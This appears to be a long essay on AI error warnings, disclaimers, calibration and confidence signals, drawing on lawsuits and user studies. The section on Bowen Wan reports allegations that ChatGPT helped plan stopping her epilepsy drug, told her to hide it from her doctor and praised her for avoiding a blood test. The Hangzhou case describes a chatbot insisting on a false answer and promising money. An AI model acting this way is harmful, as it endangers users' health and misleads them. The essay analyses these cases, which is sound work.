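There are always people using AI for the first time, and a fluent answer gives them no sign that it may be false. About a fifth of Kelley and colleagues' respondents thought that AI rarely or never makes mistakes. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, a commentary from a German law firm, points out that people who use a familiar search engine now get AI summaries without asking for them. These people may know less about AI's errors than people who choose to open a chatbot.

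ChatGPT's notice takes about two seconds to read. If an uncaught error wastes an hour, preventing one for every 1,800 readers would save as much time as they all spend reading the notice. Most experiments on disclaimers found no clear effect, but they don't rule out one this small, because even the largest had only a few thousand participants.

However, the same arithmetic applies to the harm a notice can do. If one reader in 1,800 rejects a right answer and loses an hour, the gain disappears, and as models improve, people have more right answers to reject. The argument also justifies the notice only for new users, so a company could show it during someone's first few weeks and then remove it to spare experienced users the repetition.

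### Weak tools and unmeasured subjects

A published error rate is an average, so a model with a low rate can still be unreliable on some subjects. Suppose a chatbot gets 1% of its answers wrong, and half of those errors concern a subject that accounts for only 1% of questions. Someone who asks only about that subject will get a wrong answer about half the time. Nobody can test every subject, language and product, so a general warning at least covers the cases that testers have missed.

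Many people also use AI through a company's own assistant, which may be much worse than a leading chatbot. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes one such case. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket, but a page linked from the reply said the airline did not accept applications after travel. A customer had no way of knowing how reliable this chatbot was, so a general caution would have been useful.

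But a general warning doesn't identify a model's specific weaknesses, and it can also become an excuse for not finding and fixing them. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn makes a similar criticism of companies that leave users to judge medical answers: "you basically free yourself of the obligation to provide the correct advice."

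### Grave errors and the death of Bowen Wan

A model that is nearly always right can still give an answer that contributes to a death, and preventing one death would justify displaying many notices that people ignore. A recent lawsuit illustrates this danger, though its claims are still unproven.

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died in February 2026 after coming off lamotrigine, her epilepsy medicine. Amazon was eliminating her job, and she worried that the drug's effect on her speech would hurt her in interviews. Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on October 27, alleging that ChatGPT drew up a plan in January for her to stop the drug in about 25 days, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

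Cara (2026) reports in *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds* that the complaint acknowledges ChatGPT sometimes advised Wan to talk to her doctor. But the complaint alleges that ChatGPT told her not to mention the plan at a medical appointment and praised her for avoiding a blood test that would have revealed it. The medical examiner recorded the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and no court has decided whether stopping the drug contributed. OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Wan had mainly used GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired that February.

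If the allegations are true, even a specific warning can fail to protect a user from grave errors. Wan and ChatGPT had exchanged more than 270,000 messages, so she had probably seen the standing notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" thousands of times. The advice to see her doctor was much more specific, but the chatbot allegedly went on to undermine it. The notice also doesn't adequately describe the risk that a chatbot will encourage someone to hide a plan from a doctor.

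Checking the plan might not have exposed the danger either, because the drug's US label generally calls for reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, and the alleged plan took longer. Whether Wan should stop the drug at all without her doctors' knowledge mattered more, since earlier drugs had failed or caused serious side effects.

The case doesn't show that warnings are useless, because nobody sues when a notice prompts someone to call a pharmacist, so court records contain only the failures. It also doesn't show how often such errors happen or whether current models would make them. It does suggest that the danger of grave errors is a better argument for strong safeguards on medical questions than for putting the same notice under every recipe. Wan's parents are seeking damages and court-ordered changes to ChatGPT's medical-advice safeguards.

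### The duty to warn and over-warning

Companies also keep general notices for legal reasons. Under American product liability law, manufacturers must warn of foreseeable dangers that people may not recognise. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, treats a product as defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

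People can sue over a missing warning under strict liability, which concerns whether the product was safe enough with the warnings it had, or under negligence, which concerns whether the company took reasonable care. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents made both claims over his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes another family's lawsuit that also includes a failure-to-warn claim.

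The law also recognises that a product can carry too many warnings, a problem known as over-warning. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a construction worker who had suffered burns argued that propane cylinders should have carried more detailed warnings. A federal appeals court rejected the claim, reasoning in part that each addition to a label weakens the rest. The *Restatement* requires no warning about obvious or generally known risks, since such warnings could make people pay less attention to warnings in general.

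Most Americans already know that AI makes mistakes, so a court might decide that companies have no duty to warn them of this. Companies might still have a duty to warn about less familiar dangers, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's plan to stop taking a medication. The doctrine of over-warning therefore supports specific warnings more than blanket ones.

Companies have good reason to over-warn. They can lose a lawsuit over a missing warning, while an unnecessary one wastes readers' attention but costs the company almost nothing. California's Proposition 65 labels spread for the same reason.

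### How courts have treated chatbot disclaimers

Disclaimers helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in the US state of Georgia, in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the judge rejected the claim on three separate grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

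The warnings mattered to the first two grounds. The judge pointed to the "repeated disclaimers" that Riehl had received, and counted OpenAI's efforts to warn users as evidence that it was not at fault. But Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", and within 90 minutes he established that this one was false. Someone who has used a reliable model for a year without noticing an error does not have Riehl's experience of false responses.

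Disclaimers may lose legal value as models improve. Tedone (2026), a lawyer who works on reputation and privacy, considers it an open question whether courts will give disclaimers the same weight once AI is more accurate and more widely trusted. She argues that users will become more likely to treat AI answers as authoritative despite the disclaimers.

A Chinese court also counted warnings in a company's favour. A man asked a chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. The chatbot insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued and lost, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The court held that the promise did not bind the company, which had taken reasonable care, partly by displaying conspicuous notices on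 the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface.

But the Hangzhou court said that when people ask professional questions that affect their safety or property, companies must give conspicuous warnings at appropriate times and places, in addition to a general notice. The man had suffered no actual harm, so the case leaves open what a company owes children or other vulnerable users when a false answer harms them. Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, notes that Chinese companies with conspicuous, repeated warnings and reasonable technical safeguards have so far successfully defended themselves against such claims.

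Air Canada lost Moffatt's case. The tribunal called the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot said "a remarkable submission". It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the airline's website against another, and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including fees and interest. Air Canada did not put a chatbot disclaimer in evidence, although people often cite the decision as a rejection of such disclaimers. The airline also relied on contract terms without providing a copy.

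TCI Law reports that in May 2026 a Munich court granted a preliminary injunction against Google over AI Overviews that falsely linked a publishing house and its subsidiary to subscription scams. The court rejected the argument that users could verify the answer through its links. It reasoned that the summary read as complete and gave no sign of being unreliable, so users had no reason to check.

Google's current notice appears in small grey text at the end of each summary. TCI Law could not tell from the judgment whether Google was already displaying it when the false statements appeared, and doubts that such an inconspicuous notice would have changed the result. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the ruling is provisional and that Google planned to appeal. But *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno) describes three other recent German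 decisions that also point towards holding companies liable for statements their AI systems generate.

American courts have not settled the matter either. On July 24, 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a lawsuit over allegedly false AI statements about the activist Robby Starbuck. The decision does not establish that Google is liable.

These rulings encourage companies to warn more, whether they win or lose. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, says OpenAI's victory gives companies an incentive to warn users repeatedly. In response to Air Canada's defeat, Business Law Today advised companies to tell consumers about the limitations of their AI tools.

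### Warnings written for courts

The safest wording for a company's legal defence covers every answer, because the company can't predict which one will lead to a lawsuit. But broader wording is less useful to users, who need to know which answers to check.

A disclaimer can be used in a company's legal defence without helping users judge what to trust. In January 2026, Google argued in an Illinois defamation case that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews conveyed facts, given the accompanying disclaimers, according to Law360's *Google: Disclaimers Mean Users Wouldn't Believe AI Overviews Convey Facts* (2026). Yet people read the summaries to learn facts, and most of the answers are right, so a user who took Google's argument literally would have no reason to read them.

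Specific wording can also be legally risky. If a notice listed medicine and tax as weak subjects, someone misled about building regulations could argue that the company had implied the model's answers on other subjects were safe to rely on. Companies therefore have an incentive to keep the wording vague and unchanged as their models improve, rather than announce which answers no longer need checking.

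But vague or hidden warnings don't always protect companies in court. The Hangzhou court wanted stronger warnings on questions about safety, and TCI Law suggests that Google respond to the Munich ruling with a prominent disclaimer at the start of its summaries. Companies could put the broad legal language in their terms of use and write the visible notice to help users, though a judge may give less weight to terms that nobody reads.

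### The decline of medical disclaimers

Companies have kept their general notices, but chatbots have largely stopped adding disclaimers to their medical answers. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions taken from common internet searches. For models that could interpret images, it added 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin. Between February and April 2025, the researchers submitted each question and image three times to every model that could handle it.

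A disclaimer counted only if the model explicitly said it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count. For the medical questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the size of the overall fall is uncertain. The evidence for the later decline is stronger because it covers several models from different companies. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both from 2025, gave no disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues tested the models through programming interfaces, where ChatGPT's footer doesn't appear, so they measured a change in the answers, not in the apps' standing notices.

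Even when disclaimers were more common, they did not appear where they would have been most useful:

| Type of question | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | All models, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 80.7% | 12.6% |
| Symptoms and treatment | 27.3% | 14.1% |
| Emergencies | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Test results | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Medication safety and interactions | 0.3% | 2.5% |

Questions about whether two drugs are safe together received the fewest disclaimers, even though a mistake could be serious and a pharmacist could easily check the answer.

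Sharma and colleagues also report that disclaimers on medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, added disclaimers to 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average across the four models and three image types is about 10%, which would still be a fall from 2023, but a much smaller one.

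Models that interpreted the images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation was statistically significant for mammograms but not for chest X-rays or skin images alone. Newer models may have become more accurate and less inclined to add disclaimers at the same time, without one change causing the other. The correlation is between whole models, so it doesn't show that disclaimers disappeared mainly from correct answers. Sharma and colleagues did not report a similar comparison for the written questions.

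Pataranutaporn suggests that companies may be dropping disclaimers to win users' trust as they compete for customers. Sharma and colleagues could not determine the cause, because companies don't publish how they train models to give such warnings.

Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer as "a non-optional safety feature". They argue that even a highly accurate model is no substitute for professional advice, and that people may mistake a fluent answer for one that a doctor has approved. But they want the wording to vary with the seriousness of the case, the potential for harm and the likelihood of misunderstanding.

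The researchers counted disclaimers and did not study patients, so the decline in disclaimers is not evidence that anyone came to harm. It may even have done some good, since people who doubt correct advice can also come to harm, and in an emergency this may be as dangerous as accepting wrong advice. If a chatbot correctly tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, adding that it is not qualified to give medical advice could make them hesitate.

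The case for restoring disclaimers is much stronger for medication questions than for emergencies, because someone who doubts a right answer about a drug interaction may lose only the time it takes to call a pharmacist. "Ask a pharmacist before taking these together" would probably be more useful than "I am not a doctor", though Sharma and colleagues' method would not count the pharmacist advice as a disclaimer. Google already varies its notice somewhat by subject. Under AI Overviews on medical topics, it adds a line telling people to consult a professional for advice or diagnosis.

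## Signals that vary with the answer

A warning could appear only when an answer is likely to be wrong, or become stronger as the risk rises. Unlike a blanket warning, it would help people decide which answers to check. This requires a model to give a useful estimate of its own chance of error, and people to act on that estimate. The best models now make such estimates fairly well on some tasks. There is weaker evidence that people act on them. Hedged wording has made people more careful, but confidence labels have barely changed how accurate they think an answer is.

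### Where a signal comes from

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any chatbot, although the number may depend partly on the wording of the request. Developers can also use the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible word, but AI companies often don't share these with outsiders. A low probability can also reflect uncertainty about wording rather than fact, as when a model splits the probability between "car" and "automobile". One remedy is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability it assigns to "true".

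Another method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. A chatbot that names the same year for a treaty nine times out of ten is more likely to be right than one that names five different years. But each repetition takes more computing power, and a model that has learned a wrong date may repeat it every time.

A second model can check the first, but models often fail on the same questions. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models from six companies 41 questions about invented financial documents. When at least one model got a question wrong, four or more did so 47% of the time. A provisional re-marking cut this to 14%, but the models' errors still overlapped more than they would have by chance.

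Links to sources let people check a claim against something other than the model, though they don't indicate how likely the claim is to be true. The links help only if people open them and the pages support the claim.

### What calibration means

A model's confidence is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The table compares three invented models that each answer 1,000 questions and get 900 right.

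| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 800 | 760 (95%) | 0 |
| A | 80% | 150 | 120 (80%) | 0 |
| A | 40% | 50 | 20 (40%) | 0 |
| B | 90% | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 0 |
| C | 99% | 800 | 760 (95%) | 4 points |
| C | 95% | 150 | 120 (80%) | 15 points |
| C | 80% | 50 | 20 (40%) | 40 points |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only A's confidence figures help people decide which answers to check. The 50 answers that A marks as 40% likely to be correct contain 30 of its 100 errors. B gives every answer the same figure, which works like a blanket warning, and any 50 of its answers contain about five errors. Model C is overconfident but ranks its answers in the same order as A, so a company that knew how far C's confidence exceeded its accuracy could relabel its 80% as 40%.

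Researchers often report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of answers. It is 0 for A and B, and 0.8 × 4 + 0.15 × 15 + 0.05 × 40 = 7.45 points for C. By this measure B looks better than C, although B is less useful. The Brier score also reflects how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and A scores 0.074, C 0.087 and B 0.090.

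### How well calibrated current models are

In 2025, models were far too confident on very hard questions. That August, the leaderboard for Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, showed calibration errors of 34 to 89 points, calculated with a slightly different formula. The test exaggerates the problem because its creators accepted only questions that several models had already answered incorrectly.

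Results from 2026 are better but uneven. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some could be answered only by someone who had been at the scene, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model but one of Google's newest in the test.

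Sánchez tested some later models. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents to read, it stated an average confidence of 98.5% but was right only 82.9% of the time. Its confidence was between 90% and 100% on all 123 answers, so it did little to distinguish one answer from another. Claude Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated at the top of the scale, where it stated 94.5% on average and was right 94.8% of the time. But only 65% of the 20 answers it gave with 80% to 89% confidence were right. The marking counted some correct answers as wrong because of their format, so the true gaps are probably smaller.

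Good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that none of the models it tested was well calibrated overall, but GPT-5.2's highest confidence level matched its accuracy to within a percentage point. A user who learned to rely on that level for logical proofs could make serious mistakes by relying on it when using a later OpenAI model to review contracts.

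### Hedged answers

Hedging can change what people do. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of them wrong, and everyone could also search the web. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

| | AI without hedges | AI with "I'm not sure, but..." | No AI |
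|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | – |
| Final answer was right | 63.9% | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | – |

The hedges raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points, but people without AI still did slightly better. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

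The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Even so, people in the "I'm not sure" group were right about 74% of the time when the answer had no hedge and 76% when it had one, compared with 64% for people who saw no hedges. The hedges seem to have made people more careful in general, which is the purpose of a blanket warning, though most disclaimers tested in experiments have failed to achieve it.

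Extra care had little downside in this experiment because half of the AI's answers were wrong. In an exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge on a wrong answer raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, while a hedge on a right answer lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. If those differences held elsewhere, hedges placed at random would improve accuracy only where more than about 26% of answers are wrong. Hedges eight times as likely to appear on a wrong answer as on a right one would help at any error rate above about 4%. Both thresholds are rough estimates.

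Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, examined hedges that match a model's confidence. They asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from three older models were right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people generally overestimated accuracy and rated a right answer above a wrong one only about 59% to 60% of the time, where 50% is chance. The models' internal probabilities ranked such pairs correctly 75% to 78% of the time, so the probabilities contained useful information that the models' wording left out. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

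In a second experiment, each answer included "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then analysed only the responses where the wording matched that confidence. In these cases, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But this analysis only simulated a chatbot whose hedges were consistently informative. People who used a real one might learn to take its hedges more seriously.

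Matched wording did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. Outside the experiment, they could have looked it up, so the benefit of a hedge depends partly on whether people can consult a more reliable source.

### Confidence labels and percentages

A company can also leave the answer unchanged and show a confidence label beside it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied such labels through interviews, a survey and an experiment, all in the spring and summer of 2025 with Americans who already used AI.

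The eight people interviewed, aged 16 to 29, all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high". But they disagreed about what the percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the interview.

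These differences would affect what people do. Suppose a chatbot marks a ten-stop travel itinerary "85% confident". One traveller might expect one or two stops to be wrong and check all ten. Another might think there is an 85% chance that the whole itinerary is right, and a third might assume that someone or something has already checked it.

In the survey of 1,000 people, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-play and games. Almost 95% said they verified some of a chatbot's answers but not all. They most often searched online, and asking the AI how confident it was ranked among the least common methods.

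The experiment had 5,151 participants. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong ones recommended watering the plant every day, for example, or starting the drug at 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Some participants saw only the answer. The others also saw one of these signals:

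- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with matching wording, such as "Plant experts agree"

The researchers set confidence to high or low independently of whether the answer was right. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62, a statistically clear but very small difference. Someone who took a stated confidence of 30% literally would have concluded that the answer was probably wrong, yet the average rating of low-confidence answers was on the accurate side of the scale. People also rated wrong answers almost as highly as right ones (3.63 and 3.78), so most of them could have used help telling the two apart.

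The type of signal made little difference. Labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages, although the interviewees preferred numbers. People who saw a signal often gave similar ratings to people who saw none.

Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again. The type of signal no longer significantly affected their trust or their overall impression. Among those who had seen a confidence signal, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

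The signals barely changed people's first impressions, which is a more serious problem than the disappearance of the effect. A confidence label adds nothing once people know whether an answer is right. In daily life, though, people often have to act before they know, and may never find out, so their first impression is the one that matters.

With right and wrong answers combined, trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and by 0.41 after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious signals may be preferable because confident errors do more damage. The larger fall may be partly because the high-confidence signal had raised trust at first.

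People rated medical answers as less accurate than answers on other topics, whatever signal they saw. Warren and colleagues found no significant difference between topics in the effect of high and low confidence signals on accuracy ratings, though they say the signals seemed less effective for medical questions, where people most want them.

The experiment probably understates what a good signal could do. Participants looked at one static screenshot, couldn't open the sources and had no decision to make. They also couldn't learn whether high confidence indicated a more reliable answer, and in this experiment it didn't. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study, who had questions to answer, reacted more strongly.

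Other research gives mixed results even when people have decisions to make. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with a system's reliability but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. Bo and colleagues also found that highlighting uncertain words didn't significantly improve reliance.

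### Links to sources

Links avoid the question of what "confidence" means, but many people don't open them. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment clicked a link for about a third of the questions, but for about two-thirds they said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources. Some may have read only the titles. One explained that if a title gave the same answer as the AI, "I assumed it was the right answer."

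Even so, links seem to be among the more useful signals. *Evaluating the False Trust* describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted the relevant passage quoted beside each claim so they wouldn't have to search the whole page. They also knew that links can fail, and one had followed some to websites that didn't exist.

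People can also rely on a signal instead of checking the answer. One format in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* marked uncertainty about the relations within an answer. People who saw it clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, and said they relied more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. Checking less would be reasonable if the format marked nearly all the errors, but current models' confidence is not accurate enough for that.

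### Confident errors and needless flags

Many wrong answers come with high confidence. In Sánchez's test, when the models had to search the full set of documents, they stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers. After the re-marking, the share was about half. Flagging only the answers below 80% would have missed all of those confident errors. People might also assume that an unflagged answer is safe.

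People may also learn to ignore flags that appear too often. When errors are rare, even a good flag marks mostly right answers. Warren and colleagues' interviewees thought a right answer with low confidence would be confusing but acceptable, while one said a confident error would probably make them give up AI. But they were imagining a single answer rather than months of needless flags. People may heed a flag for longer if it gives a probability, but only if they understand what the number refers to. Giving the probability of freezing helped people use advice about icy roads.

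Companies also have reasons to hide a model's uncertainty. People who saw first-person hedges were less keen to use Kim and colleagues' search engine, and one complained that it was "very non-committal". A company whose model hedges honestly could lose customers to a rival whose model sounds certain. Impersonal hedges did not make people less willing to use the system, but they improved accuracy less. Training adds to the problem. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, argues that most tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance and so reinforce overconfidence.

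### Declining to answer

When a model is likely to be wrong, it could hedge its answer or decline to give one. In principle, hedging is better because it gives people a lead to follow and a reason to check it. Declining is better only if people accept hedged answers too readily.

Kim and colleagues' results give a rough idea of when declining to answer helps people more than hedging. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw a first-person hedge answered correctly 52.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. On questions it got right, the figures were 89.2% and 77.9%. If people whose AI declines do as well as people without AI, declining makes them more accurate than hedging does only when the AI's answer has more than about a 47% chance of being wrong.

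That calculation treats every wrong answer as equally bad. Suppose the user will accept whatever the model says, and a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is greater than k / (k + 1), which is 50% when k is 1 and 99% when k is 99. A chatbot that is equally confident about both could therefore guess at the director of an old film but decline to give the dose of a medicine.

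Models have become much better at judging when to answer and when to decline. The best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals, rose from 4.8 out of 100 in the original paper to 44 for GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers the other 9%. When it doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time.

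Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, do so only 4% of the time. But a model that refused every question would score a perfect 0% on that measure, so a low figure can mean that it withholds answers people could have used. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, models often stated 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, although they guessed right far more than 25% of the time. A rule to decline at that confidence level would have suppressed many correct guesses.

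*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found little research on how people react when an AI declines to answer, and none on whether they become more willing to accept the advice it does give. They might, with some reason, because a model that declines the questions it is least confident about is more reliable on the rest. But its remaining errors would be confident ones, and people who had seen it decline when unsure might be less likely to suspect them.

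## Advice on when and how to check

People who know where mistakes do the most harm and how to find them can decide which answers to check, even when a chatbot gives no sign of doubt. Short lessons have changed which questions people say they would ask a chatbot, and how closely schoolchildren question its answers. Nobody seems to have shown that such lessons help people catch the rare errors of a reliable model, so any guidance today must rest partly on inference.

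### The advice not to trust Wikipedia

Many teachers in the 2000s gave similar advice about Wikipedia. For *How today's college students use Wikipedia for course-related research*, Head and Eisenberg (2010) surveyed 2,300 students at six American colleges in spring 2009. The University of Washington (2010) reported that 52% of them frequently used Wikipedia for background information, even if an instructor advised against it.

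This doesn't prove that the advice had no effect, because the survey couldn't show how many students would have used Wikipedia without it. The students weren't necessarily careless, either. In practice, many followed a more useful rule than the one their teachers gave them, often using Wikipedia to get started and using course readings and research databases as well. Head said they knew Wikipedia's limitations: "it has some credibility but not deep".

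Wikipedia was also more accurate than the advice implied. In December 2005, the journal *Nature* published a comparison in which experts reviewed 42 pairs of science articles without knowing which encyclopedia each came from. They found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia, about a third more than the 123 in Encyclopaedia Britannica, and four serious errors in each. Britannica published a rebuttal arguing that many of the errors attributed to it were not errors.

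Later studies found that Wikipedia's weaknesses depended on the question. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* compared its articles with pharmacology textbooks and found the German edition 99.7% accurate, with similar results in English, but checked only information that the textbooks had in common. *Wikipedia: A Key Tool for Global Public Health Promotion* describes another study, in which Wikipedia made few factual errors about drugs but had answers to only 40% of the questions, compared with 82.5% for a professional reference. Doses were often missing, partly because Wikipedia's style manual discourages including them in case someone tampers with the figures.

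A reader who knew that Wikipedia was good on what a drug does but poor on dosage was better off than one who had learned only to distrust it. *Getting a “quick fix”*, a semester-long study of a first-year class, similarly suggests that direct and balanced teaching about Wikipedia may work better than banning it or not discussing it.

### Lateral reading

Some teachers now teach lateral reading, which means leaving a page to look up what others have written about it. The method comes from professional fact-checkers. In 2017, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University described asking historians, students and fact-checkers to judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students often stayed on the page, where a respectable name or design could mislead them. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs and reached better conclusions in less time.

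Students can learn lateral reading, which means checking a source by looking at what other sources say about it. In *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, 136 students took sections of a civics course that taught lateral reading, and 94 took sections that didn't. Afterwards, the first group was more likely to read laterally and to judge online information correctly. The lessons recommended Wikipedia as a place to look up an unfamiliar source. In a study of 499 high school students, Wineburg and colleagues (2022) found that six lessons also improved students' judgements.

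The students in the civics course also reported how often they used each strategy, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly). Among those who had the lessons, the score for finding out who publishes a website rose from 3.01 to 3.53, while in the sections without them it rose from 2.76 to 2.97. But the score for checking information with another source barely changed, from 3.82 to 3.81.

That second habit matters more with AI. Lateral reading often works by revealing who is behind a website. A chatbot's user already knows which company made it, but that doesn't show whether a particular answer is right, so the user has to check the claim itself.

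Chatbots also lack some of Wikipedia's safeguards. Many people read the same Wikipedia article, and any of them can correct it. A chatbot writes each answer for one person, so nobody else may see a mistake in it. A chatbot may also give a drug dose that a Wikipedia editor would leave out.

Sources don't fully make up for this. Aral (2025) found that links and citations make people trust AI search more, even when the links are wrong or invented. If a chatbot took its answer from a mistaken web page, a user who finds the same page may think they have confirmed the answer independently.

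### What people want from a notice

Most people seem to prefer advice on checking to a reminder that AI is fallible. Kelley and colleagues showed survey respondents short notices like those beside AI answers and asked them to highlight the words they liked or disliked. Respondents favoured phrases such as "Double-check for accuracy!" over statements that AI can make mistakes. Some also wanted instructions, and one asked "how they want us to double check".

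Kelley and colleagues recommend replacing vague, repeated warnings with clear advice on how to check, although they note that new users may need more reminders. But the exercise measured what people liked, and nobody had to check anything. Respondents liked reading that AI is "constantly improving" and especially disliked text about inconsistent results, so they may have preferred text that was positive about AI. Three of the paper's five authors work for Google, which sells AI products and has an interest in notices that don't put customers off.

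Of the 890 people who gave a valid answer about their own habits, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes, and 25% mentioned comparing it with other sources. Common reasons people gave for not checking were that their questions were unimportant or that checking would take too long. One said, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

### What people do when they can check

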